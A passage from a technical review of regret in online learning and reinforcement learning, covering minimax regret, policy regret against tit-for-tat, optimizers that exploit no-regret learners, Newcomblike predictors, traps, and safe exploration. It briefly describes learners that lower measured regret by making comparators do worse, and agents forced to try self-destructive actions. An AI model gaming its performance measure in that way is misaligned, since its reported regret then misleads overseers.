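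The main alternatives to minimax regret do not have this problem. Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case payoff, which is B with or without C. Expected utility weights each payoff by the probability of its state, so C has no effect on how A compares with B. A has higher expected utility than B whenever state 1 has a probability above 5/11, or about 45%.

Maximizing expected utility never leads an agent to choose B from the full list. A beats B if the probability of state 1 is above 5/11, and C beats B if it is below 1/2, so at least one of them beats B at every probability. An agent who takes A with probability 0.42 and C otherwise expects 4.2 in state 1 and 5.22 in state 2, which is better than B in both. The same objection applies to maximin, and letting the agent randomize fixes both rules. Minimax regret then gives A and C about equal probability and B none.

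Randomizing does not remove the dependence on the menu, however. When A and B are the only options, the randomized rule takes A 55% of the time. Adding an option that pays 0 in state 1 and 6 in state 2 lowers this to 45%, even though the rule never takes the new option.

Defenders of minimax regret have replied in different ways. Charles Manski argued in *Actualist Rationality* (2011) that an agent wants to do well in the choice it actually faces, and has no reason to care whether its behaviour is consistent across menus it will never see. Takashi Hayashi's *Regret Aversion and Opportunity Dependence* (2008) makes dependence on the menu part of the agent's preferences. An agent who anticipates regret cares about what else it could have had, and adding C changes that, because choosing A in state 2 now means missing out on 9 instead of 5.

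Jörg Stoye's work on the axioms behind these rules treats menu dependence as a trade-off for another property. John Milnor had shown in 1954 that maximin and minimax regret each violate a condition that the other satisfies. Suppose the agent will receive a bonus of 10 in state 2 whatever it chooses. The bonus doesn't change the difference between A and B in any state, so their regrets stay the same. But A now guarantees 10 and B only 4, so maximin switches from B to A. Expected utility satisfies both conditions but requires a prior.

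Manski and Stoye applied minimax regret to the choice of medical treatments, where maximin can be extremely cautious. Suppose an established treatment cures half of all patients and nobody knows what share a new one cures. A doctor who would ever switch because of a trial's results risks switching to a slightly worse treatment, so the expected cure rate in the worst case is below 50%. Under maximin, the doctor should therefore ignore the trial, even if the new treatment cured everyone in it. Under minimax regret, never switching does badly because the new treatment might cure everybody. If the doctor tests it on ten patients, switches after six or more cures and tosses a coin after five, the expected cure rate is never more than about 2.7 percentage points below that of the better treatment.

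Manski's reply is persuasive for a single decision with a fixed list of options. It is weaker for an algorithm that a designer will use on many different lists, because those lists are no longer hypothetical and other people may control what goes on them.

### Regret averaged over a prior

Menu dependence disappears when the agent averages regret over a prior instead of looking at the worst case. If the two states are equally likely, A has an expected payoff of 5 and B has one of 4.5. Their average regrets are 2.5 and 3 when only A and B are available, and 4.5 and 5 once C is added. Adding C raises both averages by 2, so A still has the lower regret.

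The same holds for any set of policies. Let V(π, θ) be the expected payoff of policy π in environment θ, and V*(θ) the payoff of the best policy for that environment. Averaging over the prior gives:

Bayesian regret of π = E[V*(θ)] − E[V(π, θ)]

The first term doesn't contain π, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the one with the highest expected payoff. As a rule for choosing a policy, Bayesian regret therefore adds nothing to expected utility. It is still useful for interpreting a result. Earning 4,500 dollars from 10,000 slot machine pulls is poor if the best machine pays an average of 60 cents a pull, but good if it pays 46 cents.

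This argument requires the comparator's payoff to be the same whatever the agent does. External regret doesn't meet that condition when the environment reacts, because the comparator's payoff is calculated on a history that the agent's actions helped produce. The agent can then lower its regret by making the comparator do worse.

### When the environment reacts

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the effect can be. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

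In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a learner who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. This learner has no external regret, because tit-for-tat's recorded moves are one cooperation followed by 99 defections, and always cooperating against those moves would have earned only 3. A learner who always cooperates earns 300, because tit-for-tat cooperates in response, but has an external regret of 200. That regret is measured against the 500 that always defecting would have earned against 100 recorded cooperations, a total that no strategy could achieve against tit-for-tat.

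Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain the problem with using external regret when the opponent adapts to the learner. External regret compares the learner's moves with different ones it could have played, but assumes the opponent would still have responded to the original moves. An algorithm could exploit this by finding an action that makes the opponent punish every action equally from then on. Its regret would stop growing because the alternatives would do just as badly, but it would only be learning "how to make its competitors look bad".

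They propose policy regret instead, which counts how the environment would have reacted had the learner acted differently. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in round t, which may depend on every action so far. The two measures differ only in the comparator's past:

External regret = max over a of Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Policy regret = max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

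The learner who always defected has a policy regret of 196, and the one who always cooperated has none. If past actions don't affect the environment, as in the colour game, the two definitions give the same regret.

Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The opponent picks an action that the learner takes in the first round with probability p above zero. If the learner takes that action, the reward is 0 in every later round. Otherwise, it is 1. The learner's expected policy regret is then about p per round. With two actions, the opponent can choose one for which p is at least one half. External regret is zero throughout, because the learner's actions after the first round don't affect its rewards.

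A guarantee is possible if the opponent's response depends only on the learner's last m actions. The learner divides the run into batches, holds one action for each batch, and passes the average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the batch were a single round. Actions from earlier batches affect only the first m rounds of each batch. With batches of 47 rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating for a whole batch yields a total payoff of at least 138 and defecting yields at most 51, so the algorithm can learn that cooperation is better.

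Batching slows learning. The policy regret of batched Exp3 grows like T^(2/3), while the ordinary regret of Exp3 grows like √T. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two actions, a million rounds and an opponent who remembers one action, the bound on policy regret is about 42,700, compared with about 3,100 for ordinary regret. The 2012 paper left open whether a better method existed, and Dekel and colleagues settled the question for bandit feedback in 2014 with a lower bound that also grows like T^(2/3).

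Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that against some opponents, no algorithm can have both low policy regret and low external regret. Tit-for-tat is one such opponent. Whenever the learner cooperates, defecting would have earned at least 1 more against the opponent's recorded move, so a learner with low external regret must defect almost always. It then earns about 1 a round, while constant cooperation would earn 3, so its policy regret is high.

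The conflict goes away if both players use no-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that changing a few of the other player's moves would hardly change what they do next. Hedge and Exp3 are stable, and Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that two such players also have low policy regret. However, the stability condition rules out opponents like tit-for-tat, whose next move depends entirely on the other player's last one.

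*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, by Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), points out that if both players in a prisoner's dilemma keep their external regret sublinear, their average play converges to mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much but have linear external regret. The paper defines a broader kind of policy regret, in which the comparator can also respond to the history and change over time. Under that definition, two tit-for-tat players have sublinear regret. In experiments on the stag hunt, another game in which both players do better by cooperating but need to trust each other, minimizing the new regret can lead to more cooperative outcomes.

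Liu and colleagues also prove that sublinear regret of this kind is impossible unless the comparator changes slowly and both it and the opponents have imperfect memories. Limiting how many rounds players can look back isn't enough, because players can store information in their own moves. For example, an opponent might cooperate only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the learner defects once, this opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every later round. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of distant events to fade exponentially.

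*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies policy regret when players have only partial information about the state. In its setting, the opponent's policy depends on the learner's policies in the last few episodes, and the comparator faces the response the opponent would settle into if the learner never changed policy.

Learning to cooperate is not always desirable. Two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a proposal to regulate pricing algorithms by checking that they have low regret, since a seller who always takes the profitable deviation is competing. Such a seller ignores how the other side will react, which loses 196 points against tit-for-tat but would protect consumers here.

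### Exploiting a learner

A player who knows that an opponent is running a no-regret algorithm can plan moves to exploit it. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes randomly. They chose this setting partly because earlier research had found that most advertisers on Bing bid in ways consistent with no-regret learning. If the buyer's values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the best fixed price is 50 cents, which earns the seller an average of 25 cents a round. Against a buyer who uses the no-regret algorithm Exp3, the seller can earn nearly 50 cents a round, which is the item's full average value to the buyer.

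The seller gives the item away in early rounds to a buyer who bids high, then charges high prices later. The buyer keeps bidding high because those bids have a high total payoff from the early rounds. This strategy works against any mean-based algorithm, which is one that rarely takes an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Hedge, Exp3 and Hannan's method of adding random amounts to the totals are all mean-based.

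The auction is unnatural because it sometimes rewards the buyer for bidding more than the item is worth. If the seller may use only formats in which overbidding never helps, and the buyer never overbids, the seller can no longer capture the item's full value to the buyer. The seller can still earn more than any fixed price would bring by lowering the minimum price over time. Braverman and colleagues also construct a different no-regret algorithm against which the seller can earn no more than the best fixed price would bring.

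Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend this to games in general. They call the strategic player the optimizer and compare its earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the other player give the best reply. Against a no-regret learner, the optimizer can always get close to this value by playing the same strategy in every round. Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, it can sometimes get much more.

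Their example is the following game, where 0.1 stands for a small positive number. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer does best when it plays Down against Right, but if it commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle. If it commits to playing Down at most half the time, neither Left nor Right gives the optimizer more than 0 on average.

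Now suppose the learner always takes the action with the highest total so far, which Hedge approximates over a long run. The optimizer plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. By the end of the first half, the totals for Left, Middle and Right are 50, −500 and 0. The learner has been playing Left, and the optimizer has earned nothing. After 50 rounds of Down, Left's total has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle is the best reply to Down and gains a point every round, but because it started the second half at −500, it only catches up with Right at the very end. The optimizer therefore earns 2 points in each of about 450 rounds, or about 900 in all.

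The learner scores 0 in total, and no fixed action would have done better, so it has no external regret. Swap regret works like internal regret but allows a replacement for every action instead of just one. The learner's swap regret is 450, which is what it would have gained from the best replacement, playing Middle whenever it played Right. Farina (2021), in *Hindsight rationality and regret minimization*, treats external, internal and swap regret as members of one family, in which a larger set of allowed replacements means a more demanding standard of rationality.

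Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer cannot average more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a learner with sublinear swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has almost no swap regret, each action must be close to the best reply to the mixture of moves the optimizer used in that group. The optimizer could have committed to that mixture publicly, so it can't have earned much more than the Stackelberg value in any group.

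Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. As Hartline explains, their method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action and assigns that copy the rounds in which the learner takes the action. With N actions, the regret bound is about √N times larger, or roughly three times larger for ten actions.

Protection from exploitation can also take many rounds. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the learner loses very little by playing the action the optimizer wants. If the learner can gain at most 0.01 a round by choosing the other action, an average swap regret of 0.005 lets the optimizer earn 0.5 a round. A learner with small regret may therefore still be easy to exploit unless its regret bound is small compared with the payoff differences in the particular game.

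The theory is more complicated when players have private information or move several times in sequence, as in auctions and poker. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) showed that games with private information require a stronger kind of swap regret. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues found a version, profile swap regret, that is sublinear exactly when an opponent cannot manipulate the learner. Calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it, but the paper gives an efficient learning algorithm that keeps the regret to order √T.

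Several learners facing the same optimizer are harder to protect. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner sets the rules and sees all the data. Even if every seller has sublinear swap regret, the owner may be able to gain by manipulating them together. The sellers could prevent this by sharing random numbers in secret, but competitors may not trust one another, and the law often restricts what they can share. The paper gives algorithms that work without sharing, but these algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no method can be efficient in all games unless Nash equilibria can be computed efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt.

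*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that resists manipulation and never exceeds the learner's budget. In zero-sum games, low regret secures the value of the game for the learner in the long run. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that in these games an optimizer who knows how the learner updates its strategy can still force regret within a constant factor of the most the learner's guarantee allows. This result holds for a broad family of algorithms that includes Hedge.

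*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains why an optimizer benefits from planning ahead. Each move it makes changes the learner's accumulated experience, so a good plan can lead the learner into states that a fixed strategy would never reach.

None of these versions of swap regret solves the problem with tit-for-tat. They all hold the opponent's recorded moves fixed, so a learner who always defects also has no swap regret. Low swap regret limits what an opponent can gain by manipulating the learner, but it doesn't ensure that the learner cooperates when the opponent would reward cooperation.

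### Environments that predict the agent

Tit-for-tat reacts to what the agent has already done. An environment that contains a good enough predictor of the agent could also react to what the agent is going to do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes as a conflict between dominance and expected utility. The agent can take only an opaque box, or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a very accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

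Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the prediction has already been made and the extra 1,000 dollars is there either way. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. If the agent faces a perfect predictor 100 times, the two kinds of regret disagree in the same way:

| Strategy | Earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
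|---|---|---|---|
| Always both boxes | $100,000 | $0 | $99.9 million |
| Always the opaque box | $100 million | $100,000 | $0 |

In Newcomb's problem, external regret holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as causal decision theory does, while policy regret accounts for what the predictor would have done if the agent had followed a different policy. Policy regret seems the better guide for someone designing a learning algorithm, because the design comes before the prediction and influences it. Even a causal decision theorist could therefore advise building an agent that takes one box.

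*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, examines whether a learning algorithm would find that strategy by itself. It studies value-based agents, which estimate the reward from each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a practical way to build environments of this general kind: the environment stores a copy of the agent, trains it, and checks what it would do.

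Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based agent can only converge to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all optimal when the environment expects that policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor responds to the agent's policy, taking one box is not ratifiable. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, the opaque box is full, and an agent that occasionally tries taking both will find that this pays $1,000 more. The agent therefore can't settle on the policy that earns the most. They also showed that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments agents normally fail to converge to any policy.

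An agent can even reduce its external regret by choosing actions that earn it less. Suppose that each round it can take either 50 cents or a closed box, and a perfect predictor has put a dollar in the box only if it expects the agent to leave it. The agent earns the most by always taking the 50 cents. But every box it leaves contains a dollar, so its external regret is 50 cents a round. If it took an empty box every other round, it would earn an average of 25 cents a round and the comparator would earn 50, so its regret would fall to 25 cents a round.

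The example is also a problem for ordinary theories of rational choice. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that these theories assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent can work out every relevant logical or mathematical fact. This assumption leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. If the agent could calculate that the box was full, it would take the box, but then the box would have been empty.

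"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" proposes an alternative to minimizing regret, which judges hypotheses by what happens when the agent follows them. Each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts how much reward they will bring. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward hold up. Suppose the agent can take either 50 cents or a closed box that contains a dollar only when the agent leaves it. The hypothesis that the box will pay a dollar fails every time the agent acts on it, so the agent can reject it and take the 50 cents. The dollars in the boxes it left don't count as evidence, because no action would have obtained them.

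Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about what such agents can converge to when they play against one another. Folk theorems in game theory typically allow any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that would include mutual cooperation but also many less favourable outcomes, so the theory allows cooperation but does not predict it. The theory also requires agents to keep testing every hypothesis, which is demanding and sensible only if no test can do permanent damage.

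## The assumption that mistakes can be undone

A bandit algorithm can try a bad slot machine without lasting harm, because the pull doesn't change what the learner can do afterwards. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a trial can move the learner to another state, and getting back may take a long time or be impossible. Theorists who extended regret bounds to MDPs therefore had to limit the damage one action can do. They usually assumed either that the learner can get from any state to any other, or that the environment resets at regular intervals.

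### Getting back from anywhere

Bandit algorithms carried over to MDPs fairly easily. UCB1 is optimistic about uncertain options, giving each slot machine a bonus for uncertainty, and the same approach works for states and actions. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) credits optimism with letting researchers adapt the well-developed bandit tools to MDPs.

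The reward an agent loses on a detour was harder to account for. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter for this purpose. The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. A warehouse robot that can get from any shelf to any other in 20 steps or fewer has a diameter of at most 20. If the robot can fall down a staircase that it can't climb, no policy leads from the bottom to the top, and D is infinite.

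Some earlier regret bounds for MDPs assumed that every policy, however bad, eventually reaches every state. A finite diameter requires only that some policy does. (Theorists have used the word "ergodic" for both conditions.)

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, considers all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data so far. It picks the one with the highest achievable average payoff and follows a near-optimal policy for it. It recalculates whenever it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. For an MDP with S states, A actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

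Regret ≤ 34 D S √(A T ln(T/δ))

They also proved that, for large enough S, A, D and T, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) after T steps on some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D.

The proof of the upper bound uses the diameter to limit how much payoff is lost through errors about the environment. Suppose UCRL2 overestimates by five percentage points how often an action leads to a good state rather than a bad one. The loss depends on how much more the good state is worth, and Jaksch and colleagues show that this difference is at most D. A learner in the bad state could reach the good one in D steps or fewer on average, giving up at most one point per step, and then carry on as if it had started there. The learner therefore loses at most 0.05D each time it takes the action. As data accumulate, the errors shrink, and their sum grows like √T. If D is infinite,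 the argument fails because nothing limits the loss from an error.

A finite diameter can still be too large for the bound to be useful. With ten states, ten actions, D = 20 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 12 billion steps for the bound to fall below one point per step, the maximum possible loss. If D rises to 10,000, perhaps because a fallen robot must wait for someone to pick it up, this takes more than 250,000 times as long. Better algorithms can only partly solve this problem, because the lower bound also grows with D. When D equals T/(SA), the lower bound is 0.015T, which is linear in T. With ten states and ten actions, worst-case regret can therefore be linear even if recovery takes only 1% of the run.

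### Starting again

In the episodic setting, the learner plays K episodes of H steps each, for a total of T = KH steps, and every episode begins from a new starting state. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as a sum over episodes:

Regret = Σ [V*(xₖ) − Vₖ(xₖ)]

Here xₖ is the state in which episode k starts, V* is the highest expected payoff for an episode starting there, and Vₖ is the expected payoff of the policy the learner follows. The UCBVI algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode to estimate each action's value, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. When T is at least H³S³A, its regret is of order √(HSAT), apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for the episodic setting, where H replaces the diameter. For ten states, ten actions and episodes of 20 steps, the condition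 on T requires at least 80 million steps.

The proof uses the reset in two ways. Since an episode has only H steps, no state can be worth more than H, so even the worst possible action loses at most H points. The reset also limits how much errors compound. An error in the estimated value at one step carries over to the estimate for the step before, and may grow by a factor of 1 + 1/H each time. Over a whole episode it grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, and the next episode starts afresh.

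UCBVI assigns the value H, the highest total reward possible in an episode, to any action it hasn't tried in a state, so an untried action looks at least as good as any other. This explores efficiently when the worst outcome is a wasted episode. Azar and colleagues list the restriction to episodes among the limitations of their work, along with the assumption that the learner knows H. Theorists were still improving the analysis of the same algorithm eight years later, in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025).

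In some papers, the regret calculation restarts with each episode but the environment does not reset. Kosoy (2019) explains in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that these papers compare the learner in each episode with the best policy starting from the state its earlier actions led to. A learner that ruins its prospects in the first episode therefore has no regret in later ones, because even the best policy could do no better from that state.

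### Two buttons

A trap is a state or action after which the learner can never get back to near-optimal reward. A learner cannot guarantee sublinear regret if its environment may contain traps that it can't recognise beforehand. Kosoy shows this with two environments that differ only in which of two actions is a trap. The simplest version of the argument uses two buttons that the learner can't tell apart. One gives a reward of 1 in every round and the other gives 0, and the learner can't switch after its first press.

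Let p be the probability that the learner presses button A. It has no information yet, so p is the same whichever button is the good one. If A is good, an informed player earns T over T rounds and the learner earns pT on average, so its regret is (1 − p)T. If B is good, its regret is pT. The two regrets add up to T, so the larger one must be at least half of that:

max{(1 − p)T, pT} ≥ T/2

A cleverer algorithm or a longer run can't change this. The difficulty arises only because the press is final. If the learner could switch buttons, it would try one, see the reward and lose at most one point. If the buttons reset every ten rounds, it would lose at most ten. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's opponent with unlimited memory sets the same kind of trap, since it permanently stops giving rewards once the learner takes a certain action.

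Even the best possible learner can have linear regret here. Suppose the learner has good reason to be 99% sure that A is the right button. Pressing A gives a Bayesian regret of 0.01T, which is linear, but no other choice would be better. The comparator is chosen using knowledge of the right button, which the learner has no safe way to get. To get a useful guarantee, a theorist has to rule out some environments, aim for something weaker than sublinear regret, or give the learner another source of information, such as a mentor it can ask.

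For some classes of environments, no single policy has an average payoff that approaches the optimum in every environment in the class. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that when a class does have such a policy, the policy that maximizes expected payoff under a prior has the same property, provided the prior gives every environment in the class some weight. Ergodic MDPs are one class that has such a policy.

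### Optimal from inside a trap

One way of asking for less is to require only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it is. This is asymptotic optimality. Let V(h) be the expected future reward of the agent's policy after a history h, discounted so that later rewards count for less and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the highest value any policy could achieve after the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

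V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history gets longer. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time goes to zero.

Both values start from the history that the agent's own actions produced. After the agent presses the wrong button, no policy can earn more than 0, so the agent is already optimal even though its regret is T. Jaksch and colleagues objected to an earlier definition of regret that also added up shortfalls along the learner's own path. If the agent cares only about the next reward, a policy that always takes the best immediate reward has no regret under this definition, even if it never reaches the states with large rewards.

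Asymptotic optimality is usually easier to achieve than sublinear regret, although neither implies the other. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a player with two slot machines, one always paying 1 and the other always paying 0. The player pulls the bad machine on pulls 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The player loses only 20 points in a million pulls, but the shortfall in value doesn't converge to zero, so the player isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

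Asymptotic optimality appealed to theorists because it has to hold in every environment, and so does not depend on the choice of prior. The obvious alternative is to maximize expected reward under a prior, as Hutter's idealised agent AIXI does with a prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter had shown in 2015 that a sufficiently bad prior can make such an agent follow almost any policy that earns some reward.

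Leike and colleagues proved a version of asymptotic optimality for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. The agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment to which it assigns nonzero probability. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the first agent proved to meet the strong version in all computable environments. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those from which it expects to learn more.

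### Trying everything

A year later the same researchers proved that meeting the criterion is dangerous, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). They call an event, such as the agent's destruction, accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps coming up in which some fixed course of action would cause the event with probability at least ε. They proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 the event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. A slightly weaker version holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

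The theorem depends on an assumption, called "No Heaven", about the true environment. It rules out any sequence of actions whose value approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as its value doesn't approach 1.

The main step in the proof is to show that the agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose a robot often passes a high wall, has jumped off it nine times, and will never jump again. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the robot will never see evidence against it, because it never makes the tenth jump. In that environment, jumping has a value of 1 every time the robot passes the wall. By the No Heaven assumption, the value the robot gets stays below 1 by some margin. The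 shortfall therefore never goes to zero, and the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment.

An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore jump a tenth time. The same argument applies to every later jump, and to any computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If each jump has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε at 1%, this upper bound is about 37% after 100 jumps and 0.004% after 1,000.

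The only other possibility is that the robot loses the ability to jump, which is what "incapacitated" means in the title. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ordinary capacity to lose every means of self-destruction. This is an interpretation and not part of the theorem. The robot could also lose the ability to jump because somebody put a fence on the wall, and it could still do nearly everything else.

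The theorem sets no limit on how long the agent survives, so the agent could have a long and useful life before it is destroyed. The theorem is also mainly an argument against the criterion. The robot has to jump only because it must do well even in an environment where the tenth jump leads to paradise, and a sensible agent would give that possibility very little weight. The 2020 proof makes precise a warning from Leike and colleagues in 2016, that asymptotic optimality "provides no incentive to the agent to avoid traps" and that such an agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

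An agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of always giving 0. Otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 is 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent gives up on it. Like the player who followed Gittins's index, the agent risks linear regret, because the action it abandoned may be the better one. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop when further exploration isn't worth the risk.

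### When recovery is possible

The other response is to rule out traps by assumption. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to step t, and then switches to the optimal policy, can expect nearly the same future value as one that was optimal from the beginning. The difference must go to zero as t grows:

max over π of |E*[V*ₜ] − Eπ[V*ₜ]| → 0

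V*ₜ is the highest value achievable from step t onwards. The first average is over the histories that the optimal policy produces, and the second is over those that policy π produces. The two-button example fails this condition because the difference stays at 1 after the wrong press.

In a recoverable environment, an asymptotically optimal agent has sublinear regret, given some conditions on how it discounts the future. Recoverability ensures that the best achievable future is nearly as good as if the agent had made no mistakes, and asymptotic optimality ensures that the agent comes close to achieving it. The average shortfall per step therefore goes to zero. Because the theorem covers a very wide range of environments, including ones that never return to the same state, it doesn't show how quickly the shortfall shrinks.

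Whether an environment is recoverable depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the only state that gives reward is ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, being ten steps away reduces the value from 1 to 0.35. This loss is the same at step one million as at step 100, so the environment isn't recoverable in this sense, even though the agent can always return. If the agent looks further ahead as time goes on, the ten steps matter less and less, and every finite environment in which the agent can always get back from its mistakes is recoverable.

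A short-sighted agent can also enter a trap knowingly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.4 and the agent can have either one point now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and one point in every later round. The first option is worth 1 and the second 0.67, so the optimal discounted policy takes the first, and its undiscounted regret grows by a point per round. Leike and colleagues note that even the optimal policy can have linear regret when the environment isn't recoverable, as does *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

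Recoverability and resets are realistic assumptions for many tasks. A chess board can be reset after each game, and a simulator can restart after every crash. The episodic bounds describe such settings well, and a learner that avoided every unfamiliar action in them would do worse for no benefit.

The assumption causes trouble when people rely on it where it is false. Cohen and colleagues compare it with the assumption that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. An algorithm designed for normal errors often does only slightly worse when the errors have another shape, but one designed as if every mistake were recoverable may fail completely when one isn't, because it doesn't account for catastrophic failure. Kosoy's examples are a spacecraft and surgery, where a simulation may not capture everything that matters. In surgery, as in drug trials, the next patient restores the learner's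 options but doesn't undo the previous patient's death, which adds at most H points to the regret.

Developers could try to keep all the learning in a laboratory where mistakes are reversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it is in use, and that machine learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. This objection is weaker for a narrow system whose working conditions closely match the laboratory. For a general agent, developers would have to know before deployment which of its possible mistakes are permanent. Kosoy, Plaut and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues with their Mentee agent, all let the learner ask a mentor instead.

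## What safe reinforcement learning adds: constraints and rare disasters

A reset doesn't undo harm, so research on safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm a learner does while it learns. Most theorists in this area still use regret to measure lost reward, but they add separate safety guarantees because a learner with low expected regret can still cause very large individual losses or have occasional runs that go badly wrong.

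### What a total hides

With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret over a million rounds is at most about 1,073. This is only about 0.001 per round, but it allows more than 1,000 mistakes that each lose a full payoff of 1. An advertiser could easily tolerate losing 1,000 clicks out of a million, but a hospital could not accept 1,000 avoidable deaths, even though the regret would be the same.

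Giving disasters a larger penalty makes the regret bound too loose to be useful. Hedge needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so a designer has to divide the payoffs by their range and then multiply the regret bound by that range. Suppose ordinary payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a disaster carries a penalty of a million, and the run lasts a million rounds. The bound is then about 1.07 billion, while the ordinary payoffs total at most a million. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about ordinary performance and still allows about 1,000 disasters. It falls below one unit per round only after about 1.15 trillion rounds, and over a run that long it allows more than a million disasters.

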